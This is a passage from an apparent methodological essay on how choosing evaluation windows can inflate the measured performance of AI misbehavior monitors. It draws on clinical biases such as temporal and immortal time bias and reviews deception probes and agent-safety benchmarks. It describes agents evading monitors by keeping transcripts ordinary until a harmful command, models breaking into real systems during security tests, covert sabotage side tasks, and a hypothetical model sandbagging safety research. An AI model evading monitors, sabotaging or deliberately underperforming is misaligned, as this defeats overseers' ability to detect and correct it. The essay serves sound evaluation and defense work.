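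For dementia, the anchored design scored 0.560 and the forward-looking design 0.897. Most of the gap arose because the original dementia study had matched the two groups on age, so its model could not learn that older people are at greater risk. When Reps and colleagues compared patients within five-year age bands, the gap was at most 0.03 between the ages of 65 and 89, although it was wider among younger people. The diabetes study had not matched on age, and there the two designs scored almost the same, 0.733 and 0.727.

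*Estimating Real World Performance of a Predictive Model*, by Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs, compared two designs for predicting death within a year of a hospital admission. The anchored design worked back from each patient's death or last contact with the hospital and kept the one admission closest to a year earlier. The other design worked forward from every admission. Both models were then tested on the same year of later admissions.

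Comparing each model's score on its own kind of data with its score in realistic use gives a better idea of the inflation than comparing the two designs with each other:

| Prediction | Direction of windows | AUROC on its own kind of data | AUROC in realistic use | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Back from diagnosis | 0.657 | 0.560 | 0.097 |
| Dementia | Forward from a visit | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.047 |
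| Diabetes | Back from diagnosis | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.100 |
| Diabetes | Forward from a visit | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.015 |
| Death within a year | Back from death or last contact | 0.899 | 0.832 | 0.067 |
| Death within a year | Forward from admission | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.021 |

The forward-looking models' scores dropped too, at least partly because medical practice and record-keeping change from year to year. The anchored models' scores dropped by 0.05 to 0.09 more in all three pairs, but factors other than timing also contributed to this difference. In the dementia study, one factor was the missing information about age. In the study of deaths, the anchored design kept only 23,579 admissions for development, compared with 92,148 for the forward design, and Major and colleagues attribute the forward model's better performance in realistic use to the additional data.

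For diabetes, the anchored model scored 0.833 on the anchored test, against 0.742 for the forward-looking model. The two performed equally well in use, so anchoring had raised the first model's test score without noticeably changing how well it worked.

Major and colleagues also used each test to choose alarm thresholds. Thresholds chosen on anchored data did not achieve the precision they were chosen for, and the actual precision could be too high or too low depending on the target. Subtracting a fixed amount from the test's results would therefore not have corrected them.

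### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Hospital records contain the staff's reactions to an illness as well as signs of the illness itself. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the widely used Epic sepsis model depends on those reactions. The model updates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes. The researchers took 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and gave each stay the highest score it had reached by a cutoff time. They then moved the cutoff earlier.

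| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the formal definition. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so an order for them could raise the score of a patient whom the doctor was already treating, which Kamran and colleagues describe as looking over the clinicians' shoulders.

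The model also had less data at the earlier point, when the typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data, and the model still did worse before treatment, although the gap narrowed as the data increased. They also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used information such as vital signs and medical history. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. A good part of the Epic model's drop could therefore come from scoring patients earlier rather than from having less information about what doctors were doing.

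Record length may also matter. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within about five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If the analysis kept every score from those longer stays, patients without sepsis had many more chances to receive a high one. This would lower the AUROC and might help explain why it fell below 0.5.

The 0.87 is a fair measure of how well the model finds sepsis cases in past patients' records, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have given a doctor any new information.

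### Seizure prediction

Epilepsy researchers have worked on a similar forecasting problem for decades. Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues (2006), in *Seizure prediction*, describe the suddenness of seizures as one of the most disabling aspects of the disease. Researchers hoped to find warning signs in the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. According to Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, in *Seizure prediction*, a highly influential 2007 review concluded that there was not enough evidence that seizures could be predicted.

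Researchers later became more hopeful. In 2013, a trial of an implanted warning device in 15 patients showed that some prediction was possible. In *Seizure forecasting*, Baud, Proix and colleagues credit much of the recent progress to devices that record the EEG over long periods, which revealed that seizures follow cycles. Recordings of only the minutes before a seizure could not have revealed these cycles. Long recordings also test a warning system on the many hours without a seizure. But the devices, data and methods all changed together, so we can't tell from this history how much of the early difficulty came from the choice of recordings.

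### Why the sizes do not transfer to AI monitors

The potassium, childbirth and Boston sepsis results show that the choice of window can substantially change a fixed model's measured performance. The childbirth experiment also shows that it can change which of two models looks better. Both effects come from how evaluators score predictions, so they would also apply to a monitor that reads transcripts. But the size of the change can differ between settings. With the same kind of network and nearly the same measurements, Pardo and colleagues found that moving the window back 72 hours lowered measured performance by 0.18 in Boston and 0.26 in Bern, so there is little reason to expect a correction taken from either hospital to suit a coding agent.

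The size of the effect depends first on how quickly the signs develop compared with the length of the window. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the London cholera outbreak of 1854. Henry Whitehead, a clergyman, asked victims' families whether the victims had drunk from a suspect pump between one and ten days before they died. Cholera develops within five days of infection, so his questions covered nearly all the relevant exposures. Typhoid can take 30 days to develop, so the same questions would have missed many infections. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes a database on impulse, a ten-step window would probably cover all the signs, but it would miss the early ones if the agent began preparing 30 steps ahead.

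In hospitals, much of the inflation also came from the recovery of patients who did not have the predicted outcome. A benign agent run has no such recovery, though it may end with a reassuring summary. How much this lowers a monitor's score depends on the monitor and on whether the evaluator includes the summary. The Epic model also got help from doctors' orders, which have no equivalent in an unsupervised run unless the agent reacts to what it has done.

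Anchored training harmed some of the clinical models, but it does not affect a monitor that is only prompted. Unlike a disease, an agent that knows about the monitor might try to avoid detection by keeping its transcript looking ordinary until the command itself, so that the score hardly rises beforehand and then jumps. Moving the window back by a single step could then lower measured performance more than moving it back by three days did in intensive care.

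## Is this the same as immortal time bias?

Immortal time bias is a flaw in some epidemiological studies that can make a useless drug look effective. It resembles outcome anchoring because in both cases a researcher uses later events to decide how to count earlier ones. Immortal time bias explains how a monitor can seem to detect misbehavior simply because positive runs give it more chances to raise an alarm, but not why a window that ends at the incident is easier to recognize than an earlier one.

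### Guaranteed survival in a drug study

*Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (Suissa, 2008) defines immortal time as a period of follow-up in which the outcome could not have happened, given how the study defined exposure. Epidemiologists first identified the bias in the 1970s, in studies of whether heart transplants prolonged life. Patients had to survive the wait for a donor heart to count as transplant patients, so the studies counted all deaths during the wait in the group without transplants.

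*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with aspirin. Suppose researchers follow patients after colon cancer surgery and assign them to the aspirin group if they fill at least three aspirin prescriptions, which takes a year or more. Everyone in the aspirin group has therefore survived the first year. A patient who dies in the second month without filling a prescription counts as a non-user. The aspirin group would have lower mortality even if aspirin did nothing.

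Lévesque, Hanley and colleagues (2010), in *Problem of immortal time bias in cohort studies*, measured the effect by rebuilding a published study which had reported that statins, which lower cholesterol, cut the risk of worsening diabetes by 26%. They followed 11,661 people in Saskatchewan from their first prescription for a diabetes pill and recorded who went on to need insulin. A statin user was anyone with at least a year between their first and last statin prescriptions. The original method counted all of a user's follow-up as treated, including the time before their first statin prescription.

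| Method | Users starting insulin | Users' person-years | Non-users starting insulin | Non-users' person-years | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 3,221 | 1,350 | 53,446 | 0.84 |
| Corrected | 68 | 1,046 | 1,350 | 55,621 | 2.68 |

Of the users' 3,221 person-years, 2,174 came before they met the definition of a user, and by design none of them could have started insulin in that time. Counting those years as untreated tripled the users' rate of starting insulin, from 2.1 to 6.5 per 100 person-years, and barely changed the non-users' rate. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and other drugs, the ratio of the users' rate to the non-users' rose from 0.74 to 1.97.

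Lévesque and colleagues warn against reading 1.97 as evidence that statins do harm. People whose diabetes is getting worse are more likely to develop heart disease, which is a reason to prescribe statins, so the corrected figure is also biased. As a check, they repeated the analysis with anti-inflammatory drugs and stomach-acid drugs, which have no known benefit for diabetes. The original method made both look protective, with ratios of 0.77 and 0.90, although the second could easily have been due to chance. The corrected ratios were 1.45 and 1.84.

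Cases that can be compared with a randomized trial are more informative about the true answer. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event in two groups, was 0.56 under a design with immortal time and 1.12 under a design that imitated the trial. The second figure was compatible with the trial's own result.

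Epidemiologists disagree about what causes immortal time bias. Lévesque and colleagues treat it mainly as an error in counting time. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, argue that the underlying problem is a difference between the people being compared. Their example is whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Laureates have to live from the publication of their discovery until the award, while comparable scientists do not. Starting each laureate's count at the award removes those guaranteed years, but the laureates are still people who were healthy enough to survive until then.

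### An alarm that fires at random

An evaluator can label a run positive at step 40 only if the run was still going at step 40. The 39 steps before the incident are therefore free of incidents by definition, just as a patient must have been alive during the years before qualifying as a statin user. A monitor also gets 39 chances to raise an alarm before the incident.

Suppose an alarm ignores the transcript and fires at random on 1% of steps. By the formula for run-level false alarms, it flags 33% of positive runs that last 40 steps and 9.6% of benign runs that last ten. If the test has equal numbers of each, about 78% of the flagged runs are positive, even though the alarm detects nothing. It fires at the same rate per step in both groups, but flags more positive runs because they are longer. If the evaluator stopped every run at step ten, the alarm would flag 9.6% of each group.

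The AUROC can look even better. Suppose the monitor gives every step a random score and the evaluator keeps the highest score from each run. If a positive run has 40 steps and a benign run has 10, the highest of the 50 scores comes from the positive run with probability 40/50, so the AUROC is 0.80.

Epilepsy researchers have faced the same problem. According to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, an arbitrary seizure predictor can approach 100% sensitivity if seizures are frequent and each warning covers a long enough period. In 2008, Snyder and colleagues proposed comparing a predictor's sensitivity with that of a chance predictor that spends the same share of time under warning. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* makes a similar comparison, estimating the probability of a random alarm during a given period as 1 − e^(−rate × duration).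 With an alarm rate of 1% per step over 40 steps, this probability is also 33%.

The closest match in drug research is time-window bias. *Time-window bias in case-control studies*, by Suissa, Dell'Aniello and colleagues, identifies it in a study that reported that statins reduced the risk of lung cancer by 45%. That study looked for statin prescriptions up to the date of diagnosis in patients with cancer, but up to the end of the study in everyone else. People without cancer therefore had more time to receive a prescription.

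Suissa and colleagues repeated the method on 365,467 British patients, of whom 1,786 developed lung cancer. The average window was 2.28 years for patients with cancer and 2.96 years for the rest, and the method gave a rate ratio of 0.62. They then drew the comparison group from randomly chosen moments in the whole population's follow-up. This shortened the comparison group's average window to 2.14 years and lowered the share who had taken statins from 20.8% to 13.6%. The rate ratio rose to 0.99, so the apparent benefit disappeared.

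An alarm in a transcript corresponds to a prescription in a medical record. In the lung cancer study, the cases had less time to receive a prescription, which made statins look protective, whereas in the random-alarm example, the positive runs have more time for an alarm to occur, which makes the alarm look informative. Yang and colleagues regard time-window bias as the form that immortal time bias takes in case-control studies, so either term arguably fits the random-alarm example, but "time-window bias" is more precise.

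### When both kinds of run are equally long

A benign run that finishes at step 40 also had to get through 39 steps without an incident, so positive runs don't always give a monitor more chances.

Suppose that at every step a run has a probability h of an incident and a probability f of finishing normally, and otherwise continues. The evaluator cuts positive runs at the incident. The probabilities that a run ends at step t are

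with an incident: (1 − h − f)^(t − 1) × h

with a normal finish: (1 − h − f)^(t − 1) × f

The two expressions differ only by the constant factor h/f, so run lengths follow the same distribution under both labels. If h is 1% and f is 5%, runs in both groups last about 17 steps on average, and the random alarm flags 14% of each group.

The artifact arises only when the lengths differ. This can happen because incidents tend to come late, for example when an agent has to find the production database before it can delete it. It can also happen because an evaluator who needs room for an early-warning window may discard positive runs with an incident before step 30 but keep short benign runs.

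Other stopping rules have the same effect. Suppose the evaluator doesn't cut the positive runs short, and the agent continues after the incident with the same 5% chance of finishing at each step. Positive runs then last about 37 steps on average. The random alarm flags 29% of them, but still only 14% of benign runs.

The difference can also go the other way. If a safety mechanism halts positive runs at step 10 while benign runs continue to step 40, the random alarm flags 9.6% of positive runs and 33% of benign ones. A monitor that does detect misbehavior could then look useless.

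Data on ordinary failures suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume in advance whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent. Across different agents on the same task, the relationship often reversed. In one of their own datasets, a run's final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614.

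### Where the analogy breaks down

Immortal time bias distorts estimates of a treatment's effect. Recall and AUROC don't estimate an effect, and nobody assumes that the alarm causes or prevents the deletion.

Immortal time bias would apply in its original form if a company wanted to know whether human review prevents incidents. Suppose each of 1,000 runs lasts up to 40 steps, has a 1% chance of an incident at each step, and stops if one occurs. After step 20, a reviewer looks at half of the runs still going, but the review has no effect. About 182 runs have an incident in the first 20 steps, and all of them count as unreviewed because they stopped before any review took place. Over all 40 steps, 43% of unreviewed runs have an incident, compared with 18% of reviewed runs, so review appears to prevent more than half of the incidents. If the company counted only from step 21, the figure would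 be 18% in both groups.

Outcome anchoring can mislead even when neither group has extra time. Suppose every run lasts 40 steps, every incident occurs at step 31, and the evaluator takes a single ten-step window from each run. The random alarm would flag both groups equally often. But if the signal grows as in the earlier table of lags, a monitor's AUROC is 0.92 for windows that end at the incident and 0.64 for windows that end ten steps earlier.

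A remedy for immortal time bias makes the distinction clearer. Lévesque and colleagues mention a method that starts each user's follow-up on the day they qualify as a user and gives each non-user a start date drawn from the distribution of the users' waiting times. Onset matching does much the same with incident times. It would show that the random alarm has no skill, because both groups would have equally long records, but it doesn't move the positive windows away from the incident.

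### Survivors, early symptoms and easy cases

An evaluator can avoid unequal lengths by scoring runs at a fixed step, but this introduces survivor selection because runs that have already ended drop out. In one dataset, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 79,929 runs to score at turn 2 and only 35,554 at turn 20. Between those turns, the AUROC for comparisons among attempts at the same task by the same model rose from 0.517 to 0.653. It may have risen because failures had become easier to see or because the remaining runs were easier to judge.

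To separate these explanations, the researchers followed 63,657 runs that all reached turn ten. Among these runs, the AUROC rose from 0.509 at turn one to 0.598 at turn ten, so the signal does grow between those turns. Runs dropping out could still explain part of the rise after turn ten. For a misbehavior monitor, the main danger is that a test at step 20 leaves out runs that have already ended, including every run in which the agent deleted the database at step 6.

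Survivor selection has misled doctors about hormone therapy. An observational study found less heart disease among women already taking the therapy than among women who were not. A randomized trial later found more heart disease among women given the therapy. Hansford and colleagues explain that women harmed early on were less likely to be in the observational study. When other researchers used the same observational data to compare women just starting the therapy with women who were not, they also found an increased risk.

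*Medication safety research by observational study design* (Lao, Chui and colleagues, 2016) defines protopathic bias as the bias that arises when early symptoms of an outcome lead to the exposure. *Reverse causation bias* gives the example of tacrolimus, an ointment for eczema. A rare skin lymphoma can look like eczema at first, so a doctor may prescribe the ointment to someone who already has the lymphoma. The ointment then seems to cause the cancer.

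For example, a user might see an AI agent opening odd files at step 24 and write, "Leave production alone." A monitor that reacts to such messages would seem to predict the deletion at step 31, although the user had noticed the trouble first. The Epic sepsis model benefited from doctors' antibiotic orders in a similar way. A late incident label causes a related error. If the agent disabled the backups at step 27 but the annotator marked only the deletion, a monitor that flagged step 27 would be credited with a prediction when it had detected misbehavior already under way. That detection is still valuable, but it isn't evidence that the monitor can predict misbehavior before it starts.

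Lead-time bias is a familiar problem in cancer screening. If screening finds a tumor three years earlier but doesn't change when the patient dies, survival after diagnosis is three years longer even though the patient doesn't live any longer. Similarly, if one monitor flags the database run at step 26 and another flags it at step 11, the second gives 15 more steps of warning, but the deletion still happens at step 31 unless somebody acts on the warning. A long warning may not even show that the monitor detected anything. When the random alarm flags a positive 40-step run, it first fires at step 19 on average, about 21 steps before the incident.

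Spectrum bias comes from the choice of cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies which recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 diagnostic studies, in which such designs inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive test in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. With a threefold increase, a test with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% would appear to have about 87% and 13%.

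An AI evaluator would create spectrum bias by testing a monitor only on blatant sabotage and simple, harmless tasks. The test would leave out cases such as an agent that slightly oversteps its instructions, or one that deletes a table because the user asked it to.

### Which name fits which fault

Outcome anchoring resembles spectrum bias within a single run, because it can select the moments that are easiest for the detector even if the runs are a fair sample. "Temporal bias" is the established name that best fits outcome anchoring.

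| What the evaluator does | Name | What would remove the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the steps before a review as reviewed time, or early incidents as failures of unreviewed runs | Immortal time bias | Starting the count at the same step for both groups |
| Gives positive and benign runs different numbers of steps in which to trigger an alarm | Time-window bias | Comparing the same number of steps |
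| Ends positive windows at the incident | Temporal bias | Using windows that a live monitor could locate |
| Scores only the runs that reach step 20 | Survivor selection | Following all runs from the start and reporting earlier incidents |
| Treats a reaction to misbehavior, or its first stage, as a forecast | Protopathic bias | Dating the incident from its first sign and hiding later reactions |
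| Treats a longer gap between alarm and incident as a benefit | Lead-time bias | Counting the incidents that the alarms prevent |
| Tests only blatant incidents and simple benign runs | Spectrum bias | Including borderline runs from ordinary use |

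## Which evaluations of AI monitors are exposed, and which are not?

A reader can usually tell from a paper's methods section whether outcome anchoring could have distorted its scores. The design is exposed if the deployed monitor would need to know the outcome to find where a positive window ends, or if the evaluator cut the benign runs by a different rule. An exposed design makes a score doubtful, but showing that the score is inflated requires testing the same monitor again on run-time windows.

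Whether an evaluation is exposed depends on what the monitor is for. Testing on the last ten steps of a run is fair for a monitor that audits finished runs, but not for one that is supposed to pause an agent partway through.

Evaluators can also use the time of an incident to label the steps before and after it, or to grade how early an alarm came, without inflating the monitor's score. Cutting the transcript at that time can inflate the score, because it gives the monitor a window that it couldn't have found for itself. In *StepShield*, annotators marked the first rogue step, but the monitors read every run from the beginning. *PASTABench* (2026) marks where a sign of risk first appears and where the harm occurs, to grade how well language models time an intervention. Such marks don't inflate the score as long as the monitor reads each run without them.

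### Probes that read a single response

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Researchers often test deception probes on single responses, which have a natural end that doesn't depend on whether the response is honest.

Apollo Research trained its 2025 probes on factual statements that a model made under instructions to pretend to be honest or deceptive, then counted their false alarms on ordinary chat data. This count isn't exposed because it doesn't require locating an incident, and it is close to what a chatbot provider would see. But the lies used to test the probes came from scenarios such as insider trading, so a probe that merely reacted to talk of finance could have flagged them without flagging ordinary chat. Testing the probes on honest responses to the same scenarios checks for this.

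In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes of the same type on ten sets of responses from Apollo's work and a benchmark called Liars' Bench. They left out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of every response. In training, the probe therefore read "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false, so it had to learn the model's intention. A live monitor can leave out the same tokens once the response is complete, before the user sees it.

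They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings to measure how much the choice of tokens matters. Some probes read only the first five or ten tokens, while others read nearly the whole response. The choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 70.6% for the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The figures were similar for a second, larger model. The lag formula predicts a small effect of token choice when the signal is about equally strong throughout the response. Such a signal seems plausible when the instruction to deceive comes before the response. We can infer little from these results about an agent that works normally for 30 steps and then deletes a database.

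Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested on the same set of responses had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The best single probe for general use averaged 0.721 across all ten. Natarajan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of building a universal probe to real differences between types of deception. Some sets may also contain clues to the label that have nothing to do with deception, and a probe trained on such a set would learn them. Both explanations could be true, and these two results aren't enough to tell them apart.

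Liars' Bench collects lies and honest responses from several open-weight language models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* to train lie detectors that judge one question and response at a time, so these tests aren't exposed to anchoring either. They note that existing detectors fail on some types of lie in the benchmark, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, and a better choice of window would not help detect these lies.

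### Language models as monitors

In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues pair complete responses to the same request, so a monitor cannot tell them apart by the request alone. For programming tasks, they pair a secure solution with an insecure one. For harmful questions, they take both responses from an existing human-preference dataset and require each to have at least ten tokens, which removes the most trivial refusals. A polite refusal may still be shorter than a harmful answer, so length could remain a clue.

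A difference between deceptive and truthful transcripts is a fault in the evaluation if the evaluator created it by cutting the transcripts, because it won't be there in live use. Other differences come from how the agents behave. *RogueAI* (2026) analyzed 2,269 answers from a game in which people questioned a truthful and a deceptive AI agent. The deceptive agent's answers were slightly shorter, averaging 70.7 words against 75.1, and it asked the player three times as many questions. A live monitor could use these differences if they also occur outside the game, so an evaluator who forced both groups to have the same length would remove some real evidence.

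In *ATBench* (2026), monitors read complete runs of agents using tools and judge each run safe or unsafe. The benchmark has no labels for individual steps. Its stated purpose is to evaluate monitors on completed runs, and for that purpose the design isn't exposed. But an ATBench score isn't evidence that a monitor could stop an agent in time, because the monitor also reads what happened after the harmful step before it judges the run.

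TraceSafe is harder to classify. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a test of safety in the middle of a run, with 12 types of risk and more than 1,000 examples, but *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes it as a test on complete runs. According to AI Paper Delta's summary, also titled *TraceSafe*, the researchers produced normal runs and then inserted a risk at one chosen step.

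If the evaluator stops the altered run and the original at the same step, the two have the same length and history, so the monitor can tell them apart only by the inserted risk. The stopping point still shows the monitor where to look, whereas in live use the monitor would have to stay silent on all the other steps. If the monitor reads both runs to the end, it may detect the insertion from the agent's later behavior, because carrying on as though nothing had happened looks odd after a privacy leak.

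Chen and colleagues found that monitors detected risks better later in a run. They suggest this is because the monitors had by then seen how the tools behaved. That explanation holds only if the late risks were no more obvious than the early ones.

### Monitors that check every tool call

Some windows that end at the incident are legitimate even for live monitoring. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) presents a monitor that judges each tool call before it runs, using the user's request, the history so far and the proposed call. If an agent proposes to delete a database at step 31, the monitor reads the transcript up to that step, as it does for every call, so the window's endpoint doesn't depend on knowing the outcome.

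The test should also include all the calls in benign runs, or a random sample of them, because the monitor has to judge every call. Using only the last call of each benign run would again expose the evaluation to inflated results. Anthropic avoided this problem with its Claude Code monitor by counting false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls.

*Telling FIBS* applies the same approach to long runs. In its main test, agents carried out ordinary tasks in 14 simulated scenarios, and in half of the 700 runs they also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After every tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers and compared a probe's scores for the two.

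The onset was the first step that a language model marked as work on the side task. That step and all later steps of the run counted as positive. Earlier steps and every step of the honest runs counted as negative. The onset therefore determined the labels but not the windows.

This labeling makes the test harder in one respect. An agent with a side task has its hidden instructions from the start, so if a probe detected the plan before the agent acted on it, those detections would count as false alarms. The test measures whether a probe detects sabotage that has begun, so it would underrate a probe that gave early warning.

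Other choices may make the test easier. The judge saw each step on its own, and the researchers excluded any side-task run in which it marked nothing, so the test could leave out sabotage that becomes visible only across several steps. On the largest Qwen agent, the best probe flagged 73% of the positive steps at a threshold that also flagged 1% of the negative steps. The researchers chose this threshold on the same steps they report, so the 1% is true by construction. The false positive rate per run could be much higher than this rate per step.

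The training data in *Telling FIBS* has unusually careful controls. In many of its conversations, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. All four combinations appear. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so a probe can't succeed by associating either word with deception. The researchers also balanced the two classes for length and number of messages.

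### Controls with a rewritten ending

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compares how well people and an AI model spot deceptive assistants. Some of the transcripts came from a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI tutor secretly tried to get people to click a suspicious link, run some code or find somebody's email address. Xu and colleagues used 64 conversations in which the person did what the tutor wanted, and needed harmless conversations for comparison.

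They made 36 of these from the deceptive conversations. They kept the first three turns, which came before any deception, and had the language model GPT-4o mini write another 7 to 12 exchanges in which the tutor had no hidden aim.

Simply cutting the conversations off before the deception would have left every control three turns long, so anyone could have identified the controls by their length. The new endings remove that clue. The controls also keep the original openings, so both groups begin with the same kinds of people asking about the same kinds of topics.

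But the rewriting may add clues of its own. From the fourth turn on, GPT-4o mini wrote both sides of the conversation, including the messages a real person had typed in the original. A monitor could learn to tell real users from simulated ones by their typing errors, impatience and changes of subject, and so score well without recognizing deception. It would then be useless in deployment, where the users are real. The controls may also contain few links. If so, a monitor that flagged every link would score well, even though honest tutors share links too.

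The results don't show whether anyone used such clues. GPT-5 mini judged 81.7% of the test conversations correctly, and the human raters' majority vote was right on 83.3%, so evidently neither found a clue that gave away every label. A probe trained on these transcripts might find one more easily than a person or a prompted model.

One check would be to rewrite the endings of some honest tutoring conversations in the same way and see whether the monitor scores them differently from the rest. Any difference would be due to the rewriting, since none of the conversations would be deceptive. Another option is to mix the sources of text within each class. When *Telling FIBS* uses replies that a model wrote itself, it adds replies from elsewhere so that a probe can't tell the classes apart by authorship.

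Xu and colleagues also used 106 transcripts of agents with hidden side tasks, and here the outcome determined the labels. A run counted as deceptive if the agent completed both its main task and its side task, and as a control if it completed only the main task. An agent that tried to sabotage its user and failed could therefore be labeled a control, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. GPT-5 mini was right on 57.8% of the test transcripts, while a rater who called every transcript suspicious would have been right on 67% of the full set. Mislabeled attempts could explain part of GPT-5 mini's low accuracy, though the sabotage may also have been hard to detect.

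The table compares the main designs. The last column covers only window placement, so a design that isn't exposed to anchoring may still reveal the label through length or other clues.

| Evaluation | What ends a positive window | Source of benign runs | Treatment of length | Claimed use | Exposed to anchoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, with test sets from Apollo and Liars' Bench | The end of the response, less five tokens | Honest responses in the same test sets | Average over tokens | Detecting deceptive responses | No |
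| Yang and colleagues | The end of the response | A benign response to the same request | Ten-token minimum for harmful questions | Judging finished responses | No |
| *ATBench* | The end of the run | Complete safe runs | Complete runs | Judging finished runs | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The inserted risk or the end of the run | Normal runs | Altered runs start as copies of normal ones | Detecting risks in mid-run | Depends on where the benign runs stop |
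| *ToolSafe* | A proposed tool call | Safe tool calls | History up to the call | Blocking calls before they run | No, if the safe calls are typical |
| *Telling FIBS* | Each tool call | Steps before the onset and all steps of honest runs | Transcript up to the call | Monitoring agents at work | No |
| Xu and colleagues, tutoring | The end of the conversation | Three original turns with a new ending | 7 to 12 new exchanges | Comparing people and AI at spotting deception | Yes, because only the controls have new endings |

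### Why an evaluator might anchor anyway

Serious incidents are too rare for evaluators to find enough of them by random sampling. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. A fourth case followed in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. With so few examples, evaluators can reasonably start from the known incidents and work backward.

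An anchored test can also save effort. If a monitor doesn't flag a database deletion when the evaluator shows it the command, there seems little point in testing it on complete runs. On this view, the anchored score is an upper bound on the monitor's performance, so a low score is enough to reject it.

The rarity of incidents justifies selecting runs by their outcome, but not discarding most of each run. An evaluator who has a 40-step run with an incident already has the 30 steps outside the chosen ten-step window, so the monitor can score all 31 ten-step windows instead of one. This takes more computing time if the monitor is a prompted language model, but with only a handful of incidents, the extra computation on positive runs is small.

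The anchored score is also not always an upper bound, since a short window can leave out the best evidence. In the Berlin sepsis data, the anchored test gave a lower AUROC than continuous evaluation. Even when the score is an upper bound for each monitor, it may rank two monitors in the wrong order, as happened with the models that predicted childbirth.

A safer screening test would give the monitor the full history up to and including the harmful command, and check whether it can distinguish that command from ordinary ones in benign runs. A monitor that fails is not ready to block harmful commands. If a monitor passes, evaluators still need to measure how often it would interrupt normal work.

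### Incidents that someone finds later

The test of exposure assumes that the evaluator knows which runs contain an incident. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing old transcripts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI agents Anthropic used to search 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case.

If an evaluator had built a test set after that first search, the fourth run would have been labeled benign, and flagging it would have counted as a false alarm. A monitor that missed exactly what the search missed would have received a perfect score. The search had found three of the four incidents known by September, so its recall was at most 75%, and lower if others remain undiscovered.

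A test set built only from incidents someone noticed also favors monitors that recognize visible damage, even if the evaluator cuts every run by a fair rule.

### Misbehavior with no single moment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access and were assigned to attack a simulated company, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

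More than one step of such a run could count as the incident. For example, a model might first contact a real company's server at step 12, see evidence at step 20 that the company exists, and get into its systems at step 27. At step 12 the model is doing what it was told, so a monitor that flags this step may be reacting to behavior that is normal in every security test. A careful model would stop at step 20. The break-in at step 27 does the harm and is the easiest step to identify, but an alarm there comes too late to prevent the model from ignoring the evidence.

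An evaluator could describe an alarm at step 20 as a warning seven steps in advance by anchoring windows at step 27, or as a detection with no advance warning by anchoring them at step 20. The benign comparison is just as difficult, because a model that attacks a simulated server may issue the same commands. The evaluation group METR, which is investigating the incidents, has an agreement with Anthropic that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. Investigators need those transcripts to judge what the models had reason to believe.

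In other cases, there may be no incident to find in any single run. For example, a hypothetical model might deliberately do worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it might complete 10% of the graded items when researchers present the work as safety research and 16% when they present it as research on making models more capable.

The comparison would show that the model underperformed, but not on which items. Out of 100 items presented as safety research, 90 go unfinished, compared with 84 for the other version. The presentation accounts for roughly six of the 90, but the totals don't show which six. An invented obstacle might reveal one of them, but a solution the model never tried would look like a genuine failure.

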